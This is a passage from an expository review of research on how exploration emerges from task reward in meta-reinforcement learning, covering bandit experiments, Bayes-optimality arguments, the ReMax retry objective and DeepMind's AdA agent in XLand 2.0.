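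Choosing at random on the last step earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, an agent needs to know which variables influence which. The researchers fixed the weights and tested the agents on 408 systems that differed in structure from every training system. Agents that chose their own interventions earned significantly more than agents that had the same training but intervened at random.

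Dasgupta and colleagues also trained agents that could choose which observations to see but could not set any variable. Being able to set variables matters when the hidden variable influences several others, because a correlation between those may then reflect their common cause rather than a direct effect. The agents that could intervene did only marginally better across all test systems, but clearly better on those with a hidden common cause, so they were using interventions to tell direct effects from correlations produced by a common cause.

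Beating random intervention is weak evidence that the agents choose each experiment in light of the last. The researchers point out that working out the structure when there is no noise generally requires intervening once on each of the four visible variables. An agent that picks at random covers all four in only about 9% of blocks, so a fixed routine of trying each variable once would also beat it. Because the first four steps had no other use, the agents gave up no reward to gather information, and the experiment doesn't test whether they would. It is still good evidence that training on a final reward can teach an agent to collect useful data and interpret them.

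### Why a perfectly trained agent would be Bayes-optimal

Ortega and colleagues gave a general explanation of results like these. Meta-reinforcement learning draws tasks from a distribution and maximises the average reward. With enough draws, this average is the expected reward that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises, with the training distribution as its prior. So if training finds the policy with the highest possible average, that policy is Bayes-optimal by definition.

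It may seem odd that this works without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the network. Predicting coin flips shows why it does. For each block, draw a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and train a network to predict each flip. Among all the blocks that begin with heads, two-thirds have heads on the second flip, because coins biased towards heads are over-represented among them. A network that has learned the frequencies in its training data will say 2/3, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. In general, after observations $x_{<t}$ the next observation in the training data has probability

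$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\,P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden identity of the task. The last factor is the Bayesian belief about the task. Nobody has to calculate it, because sampling tasks and then hiding their identity puts it into the data. All the network has to do is fit a curve.

Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, because the right data for learning the best policy come from following that policy, which the agent doesn't have yet. Ortega and colleagues have the agent learn a value for every action after every history. The policy starts out random, so the agent sees what follows from actions that look bad, and it gradually becomes more deterministic as the values improve. Each value moves towards the immediate reward plus the value of the next action, which passes later reward back to earlier choices one step at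 a time.

They also describe an easier training method that produces a different agent. If the designer knows the best action for each training task, the network can learn to imitate it. The result is a Thompson sampler, which never pulls the informative arm in the eleven-armed task. A network has an incentive to pull that arm only when it is trained on the reward from the whole block.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether it does depends on the network, its memory, the optimiser and the tasks. Even if training finds the best policy, that policy is optimal only for the training distribution, so the argument guarantees nothing about tasks from a different distribution.

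The argument can apply even when no designer lays out separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that a predictor with a limited number of memory states, reading one endless stream of data, must return to some state repeatedly. The stretches between returns work like separate tasks, and training on them is a form of meta-learning. The designer then has little control over what the system learns to learn.

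### Comparing trained networks with optimal players

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on tasks small enough for them to calculate the optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin flips or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every block lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each task.

They first compared behaviour, which in the prediction tasks meant the probabilities that the network and the optimal predictor gave to each outcome. In the bandits several policies can be equally good, so they compared reward instead, using Gittins indices for the optimal player. They found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents. Separate training runs differed early on and then converged on the same behaviour. Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only the last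 few steps, did much worse, by an amount that depended on the task.

Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the trained agent and the optimal player also worked alike internally. For a bandit with win-or-lose arms, the optimal player's state is the number of wins and losses on each arm. The researchers trained one small network to translate the agent's internal states into these counts, and another to translate the counts into internal states. They then checked whether a translated state led to the same behaviour as the original.

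Translating from the trained network to the optimal player worked very well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the network distinguishes histories that the optimal player treats as the same. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give identical counts, but the network may store them differently, since nothing in its training rewards a compact memory. The translated states also produced the right outputs, which is stronger evidence than the state comparison, because even untrained networks scored well on part of that comparison. A large random network tends to give each history its own internal state, which a translator can learn to decode.

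It is unclear how far this carries over to larger problems. In a 20-pull bandit with two win-or-lose arms, the agent can face 8,855 different combinations of wins and losses before a pull. The networks trained for 100 million steps, so they visited each combination more than 10,000 times on average. With 50 arms and 500 pulls there are more than $10^{100}$ combinations, so almost every block takes the agent to combinations it has not seen before, and it has to generalise from similar ones. This is also the setting where RL² fell noticeably behind the Gittins player.

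Similar reward is also an easy standard to meet in short bandits, judging by the greedy rule's scores in the ten-pull games. Mikulik and colleagues showed that training on task reward can produce optimal exploration, at least on problems this small.

### Giving the agent an explicit belief

RL² has to use the same reward signal to learn both how to track the task and how to act on what it knows. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) separated the two. A recurrent network reads the agent's experience and produces a belief about the task, expressed as a mean and a spread for each of a short list of numbers. A second network, used only in training, learns to predict all the states and rewards of the block, including those still to come, from a sample of this belief. The policy receives the current state and the belief, and learns from task reward.

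VariBAD uses the prediction error to train the belief, not as part of the reward. Its policy therefore receives no intrinsic bonus for prediction errors or for reducing uncertainty. Without the predictor and its training signal, the design reduces to RL².

Zintgraf and colleagues tested it on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. Each step gave a reward of -0.1, except on the goal, which gave 1, and after 15 steps the agent went back to the start. The trained agent searched the cells where the goal could still be, updating its belief to rule out each cell it passed. From the third attempt, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was, while the Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to such worlds, guesses a goal position, walks there and guesses again. It needed six attempts because it kept crossing cells it had already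 checked.

Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first attempt when simulated robots had to work out which way or how fast to run. RL² did worse than VariBAD on one of the tasks, and its training was slower and less stable.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated Mikulik and colleagues' state comparison with a similar design and a wider range of tasks. In one task, the agent has to open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the treasure's door gives 10. The agent can also listen for a noisy clue, which gives a reward of −1. Across the tasks, adding predictive coding brought the network's internal states closer to the Bayesian belief, even where RL² already acted optimally without it.

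The exception was an eleven-armed bandit modelled on Wang and colleagues' task, but without the convenient coding of the clue. RL² struggled on it, and only the networks with a prediction module learned the optimal policy. Kuo and colleagues attributed the failure to poor internal representations. Task reward was still the only reason to pull the informative arm, but it was too weak a signal to train the whole network. This makes Wang and colleagues' original success look more fragile than it did in 2016.

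### Do larger in-context learners track uncertainty?

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can also learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. The evidence is encouraging for tasks that involve only prediction. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from the Bayesian belief for several common types of statistical model. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods that run a separate calculation for each dataset.

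*Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) used the internal states of ordinary recurrent agents to estimate how uncertain the agents were about the task. The estimates were overconfident under several different assumptions. An agent that acted on them would tend to stop exploring too soon, though this result concerns the estimates and not the agents' choices.

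Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers trained to name the best arm of a bandit from a record of earlier pulls. In theory, such a model should become a Thompson sampler. They derived two properties that any Thompson sampler must have. Its choices must not depend on the order of past pulls when the totals are the same. If it simulates future pulls using its own predictions, its choice probabilities afterwards must, on average, equal its present ones, because an agent cannot expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. The transformers failed both tests on three kinds of bandit, even when their scores closely followed those of real Thompson sampling. Forcing the models to ignore order didn't remove the failures.

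These models learned from correct answers rather than reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to RL². The test on imagined pulls doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal player, because its choices depend on how many pulls remain as well as on its beliefs. The order test does apply, except when arms are tied for best. In that test, the transformers' choices showed the same sensitivity to order that Mikulik and colleagues suspected in the memory of their much smaller networks, where it had reduced reward very little.

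## What must hold of the task and the agent for exploration to appear?

The agents that Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained met the same task several times in a row, remembered what had happened and learned from the reward of the whole block. Rentschler and Roberts asked which of these features exploration depends on, and removed them one at a time. They proposed that exploration emerges from task reward under three conditions:

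- recurring structure: the task repeats, so early information stays useful
- memory: the agent keeps and uses what it observed in earlier attempts
- long-horizon credit: training credits an action for reward that arrives much later, including in later attempts

Exploration in a two-armed bandit requires repetition and memory, because pulling an arm to learn about it is pointless if it is the last pull or if the agent can't remember the result. It is less clear whether the agent also needs credit assignment across attempts.

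### Removing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts started from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and trained adapters for it (small sets of extra weights) while leaving the original weights alone. They used Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the value $Q(h,a)$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

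$$Q(h_t,a_t)\;\rightarrow\; r_t+\gamma\,\max_a Q(h_{t+1},a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ had one value within an attempt and another, normally 0.9, between the end of one attempt and the start of the next. Setting the between-attempt value to 0 removes credit across attempts but keeps credit within each attempt.

In the bandit task, each attempt was a single pull of one of three win-or-lose arms. In the other task, Frozen Lake, the agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in $t$ steps earned $1/t$, and nothing else earned a reward. After every attempt the block ended with probability $1/n$, so blocks lasted $n$ attempts on average. The agent's memory was its context window, the recent actions, observations and rewards that the model could read, measured in tokens.

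In the standard setting, $n$ was 30 and the context window held 1,024 tokens. Each other row below changes one thing. Random play scores 0 and a player that already knows the task scores 1.

| Setting | Bandits | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Mean block length 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256-token context | 0.792 | 0.120 |
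| 128-token context | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64-token context | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32-token context | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit across attempts | little change | 0.408 |

The grids need a longer memory because each attempt takes many steps. Rentschler and Roberts concluded that exploration requires both repetition and memory. They were surprised to find that it does not always require credit across attempts.

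### Does a lower score mean less exploration?

When the mean block length is 1, every pull is on a new bandit and no strategy can beat random play on average, so the bandit score had to fall to about 0. Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain, so it explores in the same way in short blocks as in long ones. Its score still fell from 0.614 to −0.066 over the same range of block lengths. Information is less useful when there is less time to use it, and this lowers the score even if the agent explores as much as before.

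The memory results have a similar problem. An agent that can't remember a result can't act on it, so it will score badly even if it tries every arm. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* separates the reward an agent loses through poor exploration from the reward it loses through poor use of what it found. Rentschler and Roberts mainly measure total reward, which reflects both. Their results fit the theory that repetition and memory are necessary, but don't show directly that the agents stopped seeking information.

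A high score also doesn't prove that an agent explores. The standard bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, but so did the purely greedy rule in several of Duan and colleagues' shorter games. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with an ε-greedy player, which wastes some pulls on random choices, but not with a purely greedy one.

In some of the reported failures in the grids, the agent never reached the goal. In others, it found a goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. In the worst runs, it wasted most of its time walking into walls.

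### The pseudo-Thompson sampling conjecture

The bandit agent scored about as well as before when the between-attempt factor was set to 0, even though it then had no reason to give up reward for information. Rentschler and Roberts explain this as *pseudo-Thompson sampling*, meaning that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with three win-or-lose arms. A player has pulled two of the arms 1,000 times each, for 600 and 400 wins, and the third arm five times, for two wins. A greedy player would pull the 600-win arm, probably for good. A Thompson sampler, which acts on guesses drawn from its current beliefs, picks the 600-win arm about 82% of the time, the barely tested arm about 18% of the time and the 400-win arm almost never. It picks each arm with the probability, given the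 evidence, that the arm is the best one.

A Thompson sampler therefore needs a source of randomness that reflects its uncertainty. Q-learning doesn't obviously provide one, since it trains a network to output an average. Rentschler and Roberts pointed to earlier work suggesting that transformers can produce outputs that look random but depend on the context. If the agent's value estimates behave like random draws from its beliefs, then picking the highest estimate is Thompson sampling.

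They describe the draws as samples of the reward the agent is likely to receive, a reading Russo and colleagues warn against. Suppose a player knows for certain that two arms win 60% and 40% of the time. A player who imagined one reward from each arm, pulled the arm with the higher one and broke ties at random would choose the worse arm 40% of the time forever. A Thompson sampler draws payout rates, which are already known here, so it would never choose the worse arm. The conjecture works only if the network's estimates vary like plausible payout rates and vary less as evidence accumulates.

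The evidence that the agent samples from its beliefs comes from running it repeatedly on the same bandit, each time after a different stretch of random play. Its choices differed between runs at first and then converged. We would expect the same from a greedy player. If all payout rates are equally likely in advance, such a player expects 1/2 from every untried arm, so its first choice is a tie that irrelevant details of the context could break. After one loss it expects 1/3 from the arm it pulled and moves to another, and after one win it expects 2/3 and stays. It would therefore try several arms early on and then settle on one, without sampling from its beliefs.

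One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the agent picks each arm about as often as that arm is likely to be the best. Rentschler and Roberts did not report such a test, and they acknowledge that they have no theory that establishes the mechanism.

The randomness can have a known source in transformers trained on correct answers, like those Chen and colleagues tested. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that outputs a probability for each action. During online play, the program draws an action at random using those probabilities. Lee and colleagues proved that this procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling under certain conditions.

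### When greedy play is enough

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when a greedy agent can do without credit across attempts. The agent knows which sets of average rewards are possible and always pulls the arm that looks best. If the number of possible sets is finite, greedy play succeeds in the long run if and only if learning the true average reward of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior. If this condition fails, there is a *decoy*, a possible set of average rewards in which an inferior arm has its true average reward but is the best arm. A greedy agent then has some chance of getting stuck on that arm forever, because the rewards it observes there are consistent with the arm being the best.

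Two arms whose payout rates add up to a known total meet the condition. If the total is 1, an arm that pays 0.4 must be the worse one. Unrelated arms don't meet it, because when one arm pays 0.7, the others could still be better or worse. Russo and colleagues simulated three unrelated arms with payout rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling nearly always settled on the best arm, while the greedy player often got stuck on a worse one. With those rates and no prior knowledge, the greedy player has only about a 43% chance of settling on the best arm. Settling on a worse arm does the most harm in long games, and Rentschler and Roberts's blocks averaged only 30 pulls.

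A greedy player that succeeds in the long run can also be too slow. Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task meets Slivkins and colleagues' condition, since any arm that pays 1 can't be the target. A greedy player would eventually find the target by trying the candidates one after another, but it would never pull the informative arm, and each block has only five pulls. An agent that learned only from the reward of the current pull would have the same problem. Training must assign credit across attempts when the agent has to choose something that looks worse now in order to learn something useful.

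Frozen Lake can pose such choices. Suppose an agent knows an eight-step route to the goal, which earns 0.125. An untried route has a 0.3 chance of reaching the goal in four steps, which would earn 0.25, and otherwise ends in a hole. Trying it has an expected reward of 0.075, so an agent that values only the current attempt will keep to the route it knows. But if the shortcut works, the agent can use it in every later attempt, so trying it raises the expected reward of each later attempt by 0.0375. With a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt, two later attempts are enough to outweigh the expected loss of 0.05. This fits the fall in the grid score from 0.670 to 0.408 when credit across attempts is removed. Rentschler and Roberts instead attribute the fall to pseudo-Thompson sampling, which they think becomes less accurate when rewards lie further ahead and are harder to estimate.

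Rentschler and Roberts's earlier paper, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), suggests the same conclusion. They trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake with 20 to 40 attempts per map and a context of 4,096 tokens. The agent had repetition and memory, but its training counted reward only up to the end of the current attempt. It performed poorly when it chose all its own actions, so they mixed random actions into the first 20 attempts of each test, gradually handing control to the model. The two studies also used different models, rewards and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

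### What the random data leaves open

Because all the training data in the three-condition study came from random play, the study concerns learned exploration only. In practice, the training data must also include the useful actions and the rewards that follow. Random play easily produces such data with three arms or a small grid. In a large maze it might almost never reach the goal, and then even an agent with repetition, memory and long-horizon credit would have nothing to learn from.

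Rentschler and Roberts don't specify whether the random play that filled the agent's memory before each test came from the task under test. If it did, the agent started with information about the task, which would make the results weaker evidence that it gathered what it needed itself. The initial information wouldn't necessarily make a greedy agent succeed, since *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that greedy play can fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples.

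### ReMax: scoring a policy by its best try

Training-time exploration can also come from a change to the objective. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, start from the idea that exploration is worthwhile only because an agent gets to try again. Their objective, *ReMax*, scores a policy by the best result it would be expected to get in $M$ tries. For a bandit,

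$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\Pi}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M\sim\pi}\bigl[\max(\mu_{A_1},\dots,\mu_{A_M})\bigr]\Bigr]$$

$\Pi$ describes the agent's beliefs about the arms' values $\mu$, and the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each arm. The $M$ choices $A_1,\dots,A_M$ are independent draws from that policy. With $M=1$, the objective is ordinary expected reward.

Their simplest example has two arms, of which one gives 1 and the other gives 0. The favourite is the winning arm with probability 0.75 and the outsider with probability 0.25. If the policy picks the favourite with probability $p$, its score is

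$$J_M(p)=0.75\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^M\bigr]+0.25\,\bigl[1-p^M\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the chance that at least one of the $M$ tries lands on the winning arm. The best value of $p$ falls as $M$ rises:

| $M$ | Best probability of picking the favourite | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Repeating the same arm can't improve the best result, so the policy splits its choices between the two arms. An agent with memory could do better by pulling the favourite first and then the outsider if the favourite didn't win, which always finds the winning arm within two tries. The tries in the ReMax formula are imaginary and simultaneous, so nothing learned from one affects another. On a single real pull, the policy that is best under ReMax for $M=2$ earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.75 for always picking the favourite.

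The agent gathers information when it acts repeatedly and updates its beliefs. For each real pull, the bandit version of ReMax finds the policy that maximises $J_M$ under the agent's current beliefs, draws one arm from it and observes the reward. As its beliefs become more certain, the agent has less reason to hedge across arms.

How often ReMax picks an uncertain arm also depends on how good that arm might be. Nishimori and colleagues paired an arm worth exactly 2 with a risky arm worth $\alpha$ with probability $1/\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so the risky arm's average value was always 1. With $M=2$, the best policy picks the risky arm 20% of the time when $\alpha=3$ and about 31% of the time when $\alpha=10$. Thompson sampling depends only on the chance that the risky arm is better, so the rate at which it picks that arm falls from 33% to 10%.

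Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on ten-armed bandits over 1,000 pulls and found that it did about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB. Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, then proved limits on its regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. For $K$ arms with normally distributed rewards and $T$ pulls, regret grows no faster than

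$$O\bigl(\sqrt{(M-1)\,K\,T\log T}\bigr)$$

so the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero. If all the arms have different averages, regret eventually grows only with $\log T$, and with $M=2$ it matches the best long-run rate that any consistently good method can achieve.

The main risk is that the best arm does badly in its first few pulls. If two inferior arms also look alike, ReMax may keep splitting its pulls between them and take a long time to return to the best one. Tong and colleagues found that a larger $M$ reduces the loss from underestimating the best arm but doesn't always reduce the total loss.

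### ReMax in video games

In a video game, an agent usually can't return to the same state and try several actions. Nishimori and colleagues therefore built *RePPO*, a version of the policy-gradient algorithm PPO that estimates the results of retries instead of running them. A second network estimates the value of every action, and RePPO uses these estimates to calculate how much each action is expected to improve on the best of the other tries. It then makes actions with a larger expected improvement more likely. The formula also works for non-integer values of $M$, written $m$, which allow finer adjustment.

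RePPO relies on the value estimates changing during training and treats each version as if it were a sample from the agent's beliefs, without modelling the agent's uncertainty explicitly. Even if the values never changed, $m$ would affect exploration by changing how quickly the policy settles. With one arm worth 1 and the other worth 0, the score is $1-(1-p)^m$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better arm. At $p=0.9$, the slope of the score with respect to $p$, which pushes the policy further towards that arm, is 1 for $m=1$ but only 0.2 for $m=2$. With $m=2$, the agent therefore keeps varying its actions for longer, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

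On four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, RePPO did best with $m$ between 1.2 and 1.4, across ten training runs per game. It beat PPO with an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable choices, and PPO with random network distillation, a bonus for novelty. Its choices were also less predictable than those of PPO with the entropy bonus.

Craftax is a much larger survival game in which the agent has to explore, gather resources and plan over long periods. After a billion steps of training, the average scores over five runs, as percentages of the maximum reward, were:

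| Method | No entropy bonus | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one value estimate per state | 9.31 | 11.66 |
| PPO, one value estimate per action | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 9.62 | 11.68 |
| RePPO, $m=1.2$ | 11.87 | not reported |
| RePPO, $m=1.4$ | 10.79 | not reported |

RePPO thus only matched the entropy bonus on Craftax. On ten full Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the best values of $m$ were 0.9 and 1.0, and the entropy bonus lowered PPO's scores. Nishimori and colleagues concluded that these games may need relatively little exploration.

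The researchers acknowledge that the behaviour in games looked mostly like random variation, and that showing anything more structured would take further tests. The video-game results are therefore evidence that the objective sustains varied behaviour during training, but not that the trained agents choose actions to gain information.

### Is a changed objective still "no engineering"?

ReMax adds no separate bonus for novelty, surprise or information, and every term in its formula is a task reward. But the difference from a bonus is partly a matter of how one writes the formula. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so for $M=2$

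$$J_2(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\mu_A]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl|\mu_{A_1}-\mu_{A_2}\bigr|$$

This is expected reward plus a bonus for policies whose choices differ in value. In the example of the favourite and the outsider, the best policy's score of 0.8125 is 0.625 in expected reward plus a bonus of 0.1875. The bonus depends on reward, so unlike a novelty bonus it gives the agent no reason to investigate differences that could never affect reward. But a designer still added it to change how the agent explores, and its setting had to be higher for MinAtar than for Atari.

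Whether a retry objective counts as engineering depends on the task. If a programmer asks for ten candidate programs and needs only one that works, the objective matches what the programmer wants, and a policy that varies its answers is good at the task. In MinAtar, Nishimori and colleagues trained agents on the best of several imagined tries but judged them on the average score of single games, so the retry objective was a training device.

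Training on whole blocks also involves design choices, such as how often a task repeats and how much later reward counts. But the agent actually plays the later attempts, collects their rewards, and can use what it learned in the earlier ones, so if it explores, it does so because exploring earns more task reward. RePPO's imagined retries encourage variation even when the agent will never get to retry, so its results are weaker evidence that exploration emerges without anyone designing it in.

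## What do agents trained in large open-ended worlds do when the rules are hidden?

The agents try out combinations of objects, run into dead ends and repeat what worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) showed this with an agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA's tasks can hide the rules by which the world works, whereas bandits and small grids hide only a few facts, such as payout rates or the positions of holes, which random play soon reveals. AdA's largest version had 533 million parameters (adjustable weights), which made it, as far as its developers knew, the largest network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

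### XLand 2.0

AdA learned in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world of uneven terrain with coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. The agent sees through a first-person camera, and can walk around and lift or push objects. In each task, it receives a description of a goal, such as holding a black cube. It earns reward for as long as the goal is met, so reaching the goal sooner earns more.

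XLand 2.0 is suitable for studying exploration because of its *production rules*. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide a whole rule from the agent, only one of the objects, or only the relation that triggers the rule, such as near, touching or holding. Goals, rules and objects combine into more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

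A program builds a training task by picking a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It then adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up objects the agent needs and produce only useless ones. An agent that triggers every rule it finds may therefore make the task unsolvable. With two useful objects and ten distractors, there are already 66 possible pairs, and an attempt lasts only 10 to 40 seconds.

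AdA trained in blocks of one to six attempts and could see how many attempts remained. Like RL², it learned from the reward of the whole block, so its training met all three conditions that Rentschler and Roberts later proposed for exploration.

### A task with a dead end

In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of AdA's test tasks, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and the other destroys objects that the agent needs to make it. The terrain makes the search harder, because the agent can't see far and can't climb back up some ledges if it drops off them.

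In its first attempts, AdA tries different combinations until it either makes the cube or reaches a dead end. Once it finds the solution, it gathers the right objects more directly in later attempts. When it has eight attempts, its score on the last one is close to that of a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. The researchers saw the same pattern in many other test tasks.

A simpler task shows how much memory helps. There are three spheres, and picking up the right one creates the goal object, but the agent has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. On the first attempt it can only guess, so its chance of success is 1/3. If it remembers which spheres failed and goes back to one that worked, its chance rises to 2/3 on the second attempt and 1 on the third. Without memory, the chance stays at 1/3.

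### How much does AdA improve with practice?

AdA attempted 1,000 computer-generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules had not appeared in training. It got 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts, and only the last was scored. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA scored higher when it had more attempts. The second attempt brought the biggest gain, but scores kept rising up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as it ever got in a row during training.

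They also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, including Wrong Pair Disappears. The people first practised on 23 other tasks. Each then faced every test task once, with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight. Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. People could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't, such as using one object to push two others together when touching either of those would destroy it. AdA solved one task that the people couldn't, which involved difficult object handling.

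"Human timescale" refers only to how quickly AdA adapts to a new task. Its training took 100 billion steps, or over 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The comparison with human players may also favor AdA somewhat. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers also used AdA's scores on the 30 hand-made tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, although AdA never trained on those tasks.

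### What adaptation depends on

The researchers varied one part of the method at a time and measured how well the resulting agents adapted:

| What they varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | plain recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention closed most of the gap to the Transformer |
| Choice of training tasks | random, or either of two automatic selection methods | Both selection methods did far better than random choice |
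| Network size | 6 to 265 million parameters in the Transformer | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory scored higher, especially with more attempts |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a bigger gain for the larger network |

The result for plain recurrent networks contrasts with earlier work by Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, whose recurrent agents learned to explore bandits and mazes. An XLand agent may have to recall one event from hundreds of steps earlier. Attention helps because the network can look up stored moments directly instead of compressing everything into one running summary, as a plain recurrent network must. As with Rentschler and Roberts's memory tests, a low score doesn't show that the agents stopped experimenting.

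The number of attempts in training also mattered. Agents trained on blocks of up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. Agents trained on blocks of up to 24 attempts, with memory lengthened to match, could keep improving over blocks of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the training blocks made no difference here, because the agent had never learned to use the extra memory.

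Varied terrain seemed to matter as well as the number of tasks. In one comparison, some agents trained in varied terrain and others only in an empty room, with thousands of different starting positions for the objects. Performance in the empty room fell as networks grew beyond 42 million Transformer parameters, while in varied terrain it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two groups had learned from different teacher agents, which may explain part of the difference.

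Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance. To justify this, the researchers trained one 76-million-parameter version five times and found a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable. The differences they report are much larger, but they checked only one configuration, and the weaker designs may vary more between runs.

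Larger networks also need more computation to run. When the researchers gave every network the same total computation instead of the same number of training steps, the one with about 57 million Transformer parameters performed best.

### Does AdA form and test hypotheses?

*Human-Timescale Adaptation* calls AdA's behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration" based on watching what the agent does. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, use the term for a specific strategy, in which an agent thinks of possible explanations and then takes the actions most likely to tell them apart. They give the scientific method as an example.

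AdA's movements in Wrong Pair Disappears fit this definition, but they also fit a simpler rule of trying something new, avoiding what failed and repeating what worked. We can't tell from this task which explanation is right, because combining objects that might make the cube is both a good experiment and the best available way to earn reward. In a better test, the most informative action would differ from the most promising one, as in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit.

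This also means that AdA may not lose any reward by experimenting. An agent with only one attempt at Wrong Pair Disappears should also start combining objects, since it has no other way to get the cube. The researchers compared AdA's first-attempt scores when it had one attempt in total and when it had eight. An agent that gave up early reward to learn something useful for later might score lower on the first of eight attempts than on a single attempt. AdA's scores were almost identical across the whole range of test tasks.

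The researchers suggest that sacrificing early reward may not increase total reward in XLand, or that AdA may not have learned to make that sacrifice in training. They note that AdA learned from the reward in every attempt and that discounting made later reward count for less, which could favour short-sighted behaviour. Comparing scores would also miss any exploration that doesn't lower the score. For instance, after a dead end has ruined an attempt, the agent could spend the remaining seconds testing other combinations.

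There is better evidence that AdA uses what it observes. In one experiment, an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first attempt while AdA kept receiving observations. On tasks that needed one or two rules, AdA normally tried several objects to find the right rule, but after a demonstration it usually went straight to it. On tasks with three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. AdA largely stops experimenting when it already has the answer, so its experimenting is more than a fixed routine. However, an agent that simply repeats whatever has earned reward would also behave this way.

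### What shaped AdA besides task reward?

AdA never received an intrinsic bonus for novelty, surprise or information, but its training involved much more than tasks and rewards. The choice of tasks had a major influence. A randomly generated XLand task is usually too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so the researchers used an *automatic curriculum*, a program that picks tasks suited to the agent's current ability.

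One version tested the agent on each new task alongside a player that did nothing. It accepted the task only if doing nothing earned little, the agent hadn't already mastered it, and the agent's results varied from one run to the next. The version used for the main agents selected tasks by estimated regret (here, the reward the agent loses by not playing a task perfectly). Nobody knows the best possible reward for a new task, so the program used the agent's prediction error as a substitute:

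$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\bigr|$$

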